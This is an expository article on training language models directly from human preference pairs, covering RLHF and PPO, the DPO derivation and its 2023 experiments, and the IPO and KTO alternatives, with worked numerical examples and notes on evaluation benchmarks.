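# Training text generation models directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model

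## Preference data, reward models and the RLHF pipeline

Direct preference training is a family of methods for improving a text-generating language model with people's choices between pairs of answers. A judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers of the preferred kind. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. RLHF uses the recorded choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many training losses (a loss is the number that training is meant to lower) that do not require a reward model.

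### How a language model assigns probability to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it gives a probability to each token that could come next, in light of the request (the prompt) and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Programmers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

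log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

The letter π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01, and its log-probability is about −4.6. Each further token adds its own log-probability, which is zero or negative, so the total never rises as an answer grows. Long answers therefore tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality, and some direct losses correct for this.

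A pretrained model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to imitate good answers to prompts, both supplied by the developer. The loss is the negative log-probability of each answer. It excludes the prompt tokens because the model does not need to predict what users will ask.

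Preferences were originally brought in because of the limits of imitation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), from OpenAI, pointed out that the SFT loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. The loss also raises the probability of every demonstration in the training set, including the poor ones, and the set contains no examples of what to avoid.

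### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels mean only that the chosen answer is the better of the two, so both may be correct or both wrong. Developers collect such pairs because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The labels are noisy. When Stiennon and colleagues checked a subset of their comparisons, their hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

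Learning from noisy choices requires some assumption about how they arise. Nearly all of this literature starts from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the judge's choice depends on the scores in this way:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), so the judge prefers A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. The derivation of the best-known direct loss depends on this property.

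The model is convenient but simplifies human preferences. A single score per answer rules out circular preferences, in which a judge favours A over B, B over C and C over A, yet Lambert notes that measured human preferences may well not be transitive. The model also treats disagreement between two people as random noise around a shared score, although the two may want different things.

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes the SFT model and adds a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer together. Training fits that number to the pairs by maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, which gives the loss

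−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

When the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so the pairs that the network ranks wrongly have the largest influence on the next update. According to Lambert, practitioners usually make a single pass over the data because reward models overfit easily.

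### The RLHF objective and PPO

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy to score as highly as possible. RLHF adds a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The expectation E is taken over prompts from a dataset and answers that the policy generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, as the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, that answer loses about 0.23 points of reward, because the natural logarithm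 of ten is about 2.3.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. An experiment at Anthropic supports the second reason. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against one reward model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, because the policy had begun to exploit that model's quirks. Over-optimisation happens in this way, as further training improves the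 objective while true quality falls.

An answer is a string of discrete tokens, so the reward cannot be differentiated directly with respect to the policy's parameters. Early RLHF therefore relied on a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, and each answer's reward is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. A value network predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The update makes tokens more probable where the outcome exceeds the prediction and less probable where it falls short. PPO also limits the size of each step by ignoring a token in further updates once its probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction since sampling. After a few steps the policy samples a new batch. A plain implementation therefore holds up to four networks in memory: the policy,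 the reference model, the reward model and the value network. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy, reward model and value network were all the same size. Some later algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drop the value network and compare each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

### Offline and online training

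Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, while online training uses answers freshly sampled from the model as it changes. PPO is online even if the human labels are months old, because the reward model can score answers that no person has read. A direct loss in its basic form is offline because it needs a label for every pair and has no reward model to label new ones. Online versions of direct losses exist, but they reintroduce a judge or a reward model to supply the labels.

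The literature does not use the term "offline" consistently. Stiennon and colleagues called their procedure offline because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, although PPO sampled new summaries throughout. Bai and colleagues also updated the labels, retraining the reward model and the policy roughly every week and collecting new comparisons from crowdworkers who used the new policy. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the static dataset, and a further controlled experiment with dataset size held constant supported the finding. An experiment that compares PPO with an offline direct loss therefore changes two things at once, whether there is a reward model and whether the answers are newly sampled, and a gap between the two methods does not alone show which one is responsible.

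### Where the preferences come from

Two collections of human judgements recur throughout this research. For Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless"), from Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers held conversations with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness part, they picked the better reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so those conversations get worse as they proceed. The Reddit TL;DR collection, released by Stiennon and colleagues, contains 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Later papers use versions of different sizes.

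Much of the work on direct losses doesn't use human comparisons, which are expensive. Lambert puts the price at a dollar or more each, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. The most popular alternative is the dataset from *UltraFeedback* (2023), in which OpenAI's GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt. Researchers usually train on a version reduced to pairs. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the answer with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one, and one of the remaining three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. That leaves about 61,000 training pairs. No human chose between the answers, although papers that train on these pairs commonly speak of aligning models with human preferences.

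### How researchers measure the result

The basic measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's answer to another's. Using human judges, Stiennon and colleagues found that their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with feedback, beat the summaries written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size did so 43% of the time. Length complicated the comparison even with human judges, because the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rates against the human-written summaries by about five percentage points.

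Most recent experiments use a language model as the judge, and the length problem is worse there. In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge also built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easy it is to inflate the win rate. The same model scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

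Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. With this correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. However, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction can fail, because the regression can estimate the effect of length only for a model that gives some short answers and some long ones, and AlpacaEval does not check for this.

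ArenaHard, the other common test, uses harder questions. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) filtered 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500, most of them technical. A judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline's answer on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, since judges tend to favour one position. Among 20 leading models, the test separated 87.4% of pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, against 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

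These figures describe how well the tests rank well-known models, which often differ a great deal. Two copies of one model trained with different losses may differ by only a few points, and a high correlation with Chatbot Arena is weak evidence that a test can rank them correctly. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while the reverse is true of data from AI judges. An experiment that trains on GPT-4's ratings and also uses GPT-4 as the judge mainly measures how well a loss transmits GPT-4's preferences, including its preference for long answers. Mixed designs are also common. The summarisation experiments in *From r to Q* (2024), for example, trained on the human TL;DR labels and used GPT-4 as the judge.

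### The point in dispute

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) objected that the RLHF pipeline is complex and often unstable, because it trains several networks and samples from the policy throughout. They proposed dropping the reward model and training the policy directly on the preference pairs with a classification loss, a method they called DPO. This gives up the reward model's ability to grade answers that nobody has labelled. Researchers disagree about how much that reduces quality, whether a better loss can make up the difference, and whether any of this matters much compared with the choice of data and starting model.

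## The case that one direct loss can replace the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues were not the first to train a language model directly on comparisons. The most obvious loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one:

−log π(chosen) + α · log π(rejected)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the loss lowers the probability of the rejected answer. They trained models with this loss as a baseline, and the summaries of Reddit posts were unusable. A summary might open with a few words and then repeat "when" scores of times. They attributed this to the lack of any limit on how far the loss lowers the rejected answer's probability. DPO also raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, but it scales these changes by a weight derived from the RLHF objective.

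### Direct losses before DPO

The baseline took its name, "unlikelihood", from a method with a safer loss. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) described that method in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, which aimed to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. For an unwanted token with probability p, they used the loss −log(1 − p), which flattens out as p approaches zero. Cutting p from 1% to 0.01% lowers this loss by only 0.01. The same cut lowers log p, the term in the baseline, by 4.6, as does every further hundredfold cut.

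Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data, shows that lowering a text's probability without a limit can damage the model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) lowered the log-probability of biographies of fictitious authors. Each update changed the model by a roughly constant amount, even after it had forgotten the text, and soon its general ability collapsed and it wrote gibberish. When the task was to forget just two of the 200 authors, forgetting was best after six updates and then deteriorated sharply.

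The damage spreads beyond the rejected answer because of how a model computes probabilities. It gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Pushing one token down raises the scores of all the others, each in proportion to the probability it already has. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. One update of size 1, applied directly to the scores, cuts that token to 0.16%. It also cuts the two middle tokens to 2.3% and 1.8%, and raises the first to 95.8%. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They found that it is worst when the rejected text was already unlikely, and suggest that it can leave a model repeating the same phrases.

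Two methods from April and May 2023 avoided an unlimited push by switching it off once the model ranked the answers correctly. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, scored each answer by its log-probability divided by its length in tokens. For every pair, the loss was

max(0, score(worse) − score(better))

which is zero as soon as the better answer scores higher. They added an ordinary SFT loss on the best answer and needed no reference model. On the Anthropic HH data their method and PPO reached the same average reward, −1.03, from the same starting model. Human judges preferred RRHF in 27 comparisons and PPO in 25, with 48 ties. However, a reward model had ranked the training answers, and the same reward model did the automatic scoring.

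Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept pushing until the chosen answer led by a fixed gap δ:

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ · log π(target)

The last term is an SFT loss with weight λ, which keeps the model close to its starting point. One variant applied the loss directly to the human comparisons from the TL;DR dataset, with no reward model. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and their length never stabilized. Getting a good model required stopping training early, at a point chosen using a separate ranking network. The resulting summaries averaged 41 words, against 27 for the human-written ones.

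Their other variant was more stable. It sampled new summaries from the SFT model and used the ranking network to sort them into pairs. Human judges preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of Stiennon and colleagues' PPO model 66% of the time, even though the resulting model had 770 million parameters and the PPO model had 6 billion. The ranking network, however, had 11 billion. When an ordinary reward model was used for the sorting instead, the preference fell to 56%, which was not statistically significant.

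These results showed that a ranking loss could compete with PPO, but the strongest results still depended on a separate network to judge answers. The losses also had no principled way to set how far apart the two probabilities should end up. RRHF stopped pushing them apart once they were in the correct order, while SLiC-HF continued until the gap reached a hand-set size.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

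The derivation of DPO solves for the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective, expresses the reward in terms of that policy, and substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model.

Since the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, the whole RLHF objective fits into one average for each prompt:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

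minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, in which exp(r/β) multiplies each reference probability. These products do not sum to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total solves the problem. The total is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over every possible answer y

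The quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ π\* ) − log Z(x), where

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and dividing by the total gives 18%, 29% and 53%. The best answer becomes the most likely, but the others keep a substantial share. With β at 0.1, the best answer's probability rises above 99.9%.

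Researchers knew this formula before DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. The formula's drawback was that nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens.

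Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. They took logarithms and solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

This holds for any reward, including the hidden score that the Bradley-Terry model assumes behind people's choices. That model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), and it disappears in the subtraction:

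P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · log( π\*(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β · log( π\*(B) / π_ref(B) ) )

The right-hand side contains no reward and no partition function. It gives the probability of a human choice in terms of the ideal policy and the reference model alone. The last step is to replace π\* with the policy in training and adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The loss for one preference pair is

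L = −log σ( β · Δ )

Δ = log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

Δ is the margin, meaning how much more the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen relative to the reference model than that of the rejected answer. The loss has the same form as the usual loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward, β · log( π / π_ref ), in place of the reward model's score. A policy trained this way can score answers as well as write them.

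The procedure is much simpler than PPO. Training needs the log-probabilities of two existing answers under two networks, the policy and the reference model. It samples no text and has no value network. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training. The loss takes a few lines of code. If the data contain rankings of several answers instead of pairs, the same substitution works in the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings.

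The DPO paper also attributes PPO's instability partly to the partition function, Z(x). PPO can reach the same optimum without an estimate of log Z(x), but its updates then vary a great deal from one batch to the next. A value network can reduce this variation by estimating the term, but the network is itself hard to train. DPO doesn't need the estimate because the term cancels out of its loss.

### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

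DPO uses rewards of one special form, β times a log-ratio of probabilities. The main theorem in the DPO paper shows that this form is general enough. Two rewards belong to the same class if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They then predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal policy, because the difference is the same for every answer. The theorem shows that every class contains a reward of DPO's form, so using only this form does not limit the preferences or optimal policies that DPO can represent.

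By the theorem, every class contains a reward of the form β · log( π / π_ref ) if β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The proof subtracts β · log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward in the class. This leaves the implicit reward of that class's optimal policy. A further proposition shows that each class contains exactly one such reward. If the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes people's choices, fitting the policy to enough comparisons should lead to the same policy as fitting a perfect reward model and optimising it perfectly.

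The theorem concerns which rewards a policy can express in principle, and it assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. It does not establish that training on a finite set of pairs will find the right policy. A real network also has too few parameters to represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the nearest reward the network can express, and that which reward is nearest depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

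### The gradient and a worked example

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each update, and makes clear how DPO differs from the failed baseline. For one pair it is

−β · σ(−β · Δ) · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

The bracketed term raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−β · Δ) weights each pair by the probability, under the implicit reward, that a judge would pick the rejected answer. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight falls as training increases its margin.

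For example, the reference model might assign log-probabilities of −40 to the chosen answer and −38 to the rejected one. After some training with β at 0.1, the policy assigns them −39 and −41. The chosen answer has gained 1 relative to the reference model and the rejected answer has lost 3, so the margin is 1 − (−3) = 4. Multiplying by β gives 0.4, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.513 and the weight from 0.50 to 0.40.

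| Margin Δ | Implied chance that a judge picks the chosen answer | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 40% | 0.913 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The table also shows the effect of β. If 60% of judges would choose the first answer, the margin under the Bradley-Terry model is 4 when β is 0.1 and 0.8 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the policy match the same preferences while staying closer to the reference model, as a heavier KL penalty does in RLHF.

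The margin measures change from the reference model, which in this example favoured the rejected answer. If training had stopped at −39.5 and −38.5, the margin would have been 1 and the loss would have improved to 0.644, even though the rejected answer would still have been more likely. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regard this as a flaw in DPO, but they acknowledge that the optimal RLHF policy can also favour the rejected answer when the reference model strongly favours it.

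The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight, because its probabilities are fixed and drop out of the bracket. With α at 1, the failed baseline has the same bracket but a constant weight, so the only difference is that DPO's weight shrinks. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that keeps only the rejected answers. They proved for a simple classifier that, with the weight, the distance from the starting model grows as the logarithm of the number of updates instead of in proportion to it. Some danger remains even with the weight, since Ren and Sutherland also observed the squeezing effect in DPO after long training on answers from other sources.

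### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested whether DPO optimises the RLHF objective on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier scored how positive the text was. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label the preferred text in each of the six possible pairs. Over 22 training runs with different settings, they measured the reward each method achieved and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores as its reward.

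In that last comparison, PPO used the true reward, so its shortfall must come from the optimisation rather than from errors in a reward model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that DPO is easier to optimise. It is weaker evidence about the best that PPO could do, since by definition nothing could beat a perfectly optimised PPO run with the true reward.

The summarisation experiment used human preferences from the TL;DR collection. DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, which make token choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Further supervised training on the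 chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve the model, so the gain depended on learning from the rejected summaries as well.

To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers asked 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford, to compare summaries from the two methods. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. This lead is modest and the sample is small. The judgements covered only roughly 150 pairs of summaries, most of them judged by two people, who agreed only 65% of the time. GPT-4's verdict depended on the wording of its instructions. It favoured DPO 54% of the time when the researchers asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when they did not. They used the concise wording for their main results because it came closer to the human judgements.

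DPO also did better than PPO when the two summarisation models were given a different kind of text, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 31% and 23%. DPO did better even though PPO also trains on Reddit posts that have no human comparisons, which might have been expected to help it transfer. However, both models lost to the reference summaries most of the time, and this was a single test of one pair of models.

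The evidence on dialogue is less direct. The researchers trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the Anthropic HH data. They could not find a usable PPO model for comparison, since the public one they tried did no better than the original Pythia, whatever the prompt or temperature. They instead used best-of-128 sampling, in which the model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. DPO matched or beat this method, and was the only method that needed little computation whose answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset. The result shows that DPO can compete with one use of a reward model, but not how it compares with a policy trained by PPO on the same dialogues.

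GPT-4 was also the judge here, and it was not always reliable. When one user asked for the sum of 7 and 2, the chosen answer in the dataset was 11. The DPO model correctly answered 9, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the answer of 11 and called it accurate.

*Direct Preference Optimization* notes that its experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters. It also leaves open whether DPO might suffer from over-optimisation, since its win rate on dialogue fell slightly late in training.

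They were more confident about DPO's ease of use. They wrote that it performed as well as existing methods or better "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings a developer chooses before training. They had not seriously tuned β for summarisation and suggested that DPO might do better still if someone did, though they set it to 0.5 for that task instead of their default of 0.1. Lambert, however, recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that it took others until about the autumn of 2023 to work out which data and settings made DPO work.

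## The case for changing the loss: IPO and KTO

Some critics of DPO accept that a policy can learn directly from people's judgements but reject its assumptions about them. Two alternatives appeared within a year of DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Google DeepMind, drops the Bradley-Terry model, under which a unanimous preference implies an infinite difference in score. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Stanford University and Contextual AI, replaces pairs of answers with single answers that someone has marked as good or bad.

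### Unanimous labels and infinite margins

Suppose many people judge the same two answers, and a share p of them prefer the first. DPO's loss is then lowest at one particular margin, which follows from a formula that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give for the ideal policy:

best Δ = (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

If 80% agree, the odds are 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so with β at 0.1 the best margin is 13.9. As p approaches 100%, the odds and the best margin both grow without limit.

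Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when every label favours the same answer, the best policy under DPO gives the other answer a probability of zero, however large β is. A larger β normally shrinks the best margin in proportion, but here the margin is infinite and stays infinite when divided by any β, so the KL penalty, whose strength β sets, no longer restrains the policy.

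Most pairs in preference data are recorded as unanimous because they have only one label, however a larger group would have voted. Even with three labels per pair, an answer that 80% of people prefer gets all three votes about half the time.

RLHF starts with the same labels and usually the same Bradley-Terry model, but it overfits less than DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which doesn't fit unanimous preferences perfectly. Developers regularise it, so its scores stay finite. If it scores two answers 3 points apart, the optimal policy's margin between them is 3/β, which is 30 when β is 0.1 and 6 when β is 0.5. Raising β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as the KL penalty is meant to do. DPO has no separately regularised reward model to limit the margin in this way.

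### IPO's squared loss

The IPO paper attributes the problem to how heavily the RLHF objective rewards small gains near certainty. It defines a general objective that rewards an answer according to a function of the probability that a judge prefers it to another answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO both correspond to using the log-odds of that probability. Raising the probability from 50% to 60% then adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

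IPO uses the probability itself, so the same two improvements are worth 0.1 and 0.009. It values an answer by its average win rate against answers from the policy that produced the data. This rate is always between 0 and 1 and is defined even if preferences are circular, so IPO does not need to assume a hidden score behind each choice.

The derivation then runs much like DPO's. Under the optimal policy, the margin between two answers equals the difference between their average win rates, divided by β. Nobody knows these win rates, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that recorded labels can take their place. Each label enters twice. In the recorded order, with the chosen answer first, the target for the margin is 1/β, and in the reverse order it is zero. Adding the two squared errors gives, up to constants, a single squared error with a target halfway between:

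L = ( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but IPO's rises once the margin passes 5, so further updates pull it back. If labellers disagree, each dissenting label has a target of −5, and the best margin is the average of the targets. At 80% agreement, this is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

| Labels favouring the first answer | DPO's best margin (β = 0.1) | IPO's best margin (β = 0.1) |
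|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

Because margins are logarithms, a margin of 3 multiplies the odds between the two answers by 20, a margin of 5 by 148, and a margin of 13.9 by about a million.

However, much of the difference at moderate agreement is only a matter of scale. If IPO's β were 0.025, its best margins at 60%, 80% and 100% agreement would be 4, 12 and 20, and the first two are close to DPO's. An experiment that runs both losses at the same β therefore restrains the model more strongly under IPO than under DPO. No choice of β can limit DPO's best margin at full agreement.

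Tang, Guo and colleagues later placed DPO, IPO and SLiC in one family of losses, each defined by a convex function, and linked the function's shape to how the method keeps the policy close to the reference model. As the policy widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference model, DPO's loss falls ever more slowly but never stops falling, SLiC's hinge loss becomes flat at a set gap, and IPO's squared loss reaches a minimum and then rises.

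### The evidence for IPO

The IPO paper's examples are all bandit problems, in which a policy picks from a handful of options without a prompt. It contains no experiment with a language model. In the simplest example, a reference policy picks each of two options half the time, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's optimal policy picks the first option every time at any β. IPO's optimal policy picks it 99% of the time when β is 0.1, 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10.

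A second example has three options and one recorded comparison for each pair, which give a consistent ranking. After 18,000 updates, DPO always picked the top option at every β the researchers tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. They also found that if an option never wins a comparison, DPO drives its probability to zero. They expect this to matter more for language models, because most possible answers appear rarely or never in the data.

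These experiments confirm the mathematics, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues go too far in calling them "sufficient to prove" that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences than DPO. Each option in the experiments has its own adjustable parameter, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all prompts and answers. Training also continues long after the policy has learned the ranking, but developers of language models rarely pass over the data more than a few times. The researchers leave tests on language models to future work.

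A later theoretical result favours IPO. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that IPO is equivalent to Nash mirror descent, an algorithm from game theory. With freshly sampled answers, training with IPO's loss amounts to using self-play to search for a Nash equilibrium. This is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, after accounting for the pull towards the reference model. Such a policy exists even if preferences are circular.

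Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used open-source training library, averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer in its version of IPO but adds them up in DPO, according to the *TRL documentation*. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an average gap of 5 per token is a total margin of 500. A β taken from the formula above therefore restrains the model far less in this library than the formula suggests.

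### KTO: learning from single answers

Preference pairs are uncommon outside research. A company with a chatbot can more easily learn whether a user liked an answer than get the user to compare two. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that such feedback is cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than pairs.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports a crude experiment which suggests that labels marking each answer as good or bad might be enough to train on. Every chosen answer was given a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, and models were trained on these rewards with a version of PPO that used only the fixed dataset. This method matched DPO on six of seven models and fell well behind only on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. It was also unstable and sensitive to its settings, which led to the search for a better loss.

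KTO's design comes from prospect theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each additional dollar matters less the further the outcome is from that point, and losses matter more than equal gains. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, the median participant weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

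KTO treats an answer's log-ratio, r = log( π / π_ref ), as the outcome. Its loss for one answer is

good answer: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]

bad answer: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ]

In KTO, the reference point z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Training rewards the policy for raising a good answer's probability by more than it has raised the probability of its own answers on average. If β is 0.1, z₀ is 2 and a good answer has a log-ratio of 4, the loss is 0.45. If the policy reached that log-ratio through a change that also raised z₀ to 4, the loss would be 0.50, the same as before training. DPO uses the rejected answer's log-ratio in place of z₀.

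Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy throughout training. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. KTO treats z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient.

The weights λ_D and λ_U, for desirable and undesirable answers, represent loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so the loss function treats gains and losses equally. They also correct for unequal numbers of labels. The researchers recommend that the total weight on good answers be between 1 and 1.5 times the total on bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, λ_D would be 10 to 15 and λ_U would be 1. This slightly favours gains, the opposite of loss aversion, but the researchers suggest giving more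 weight to the bad answers for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

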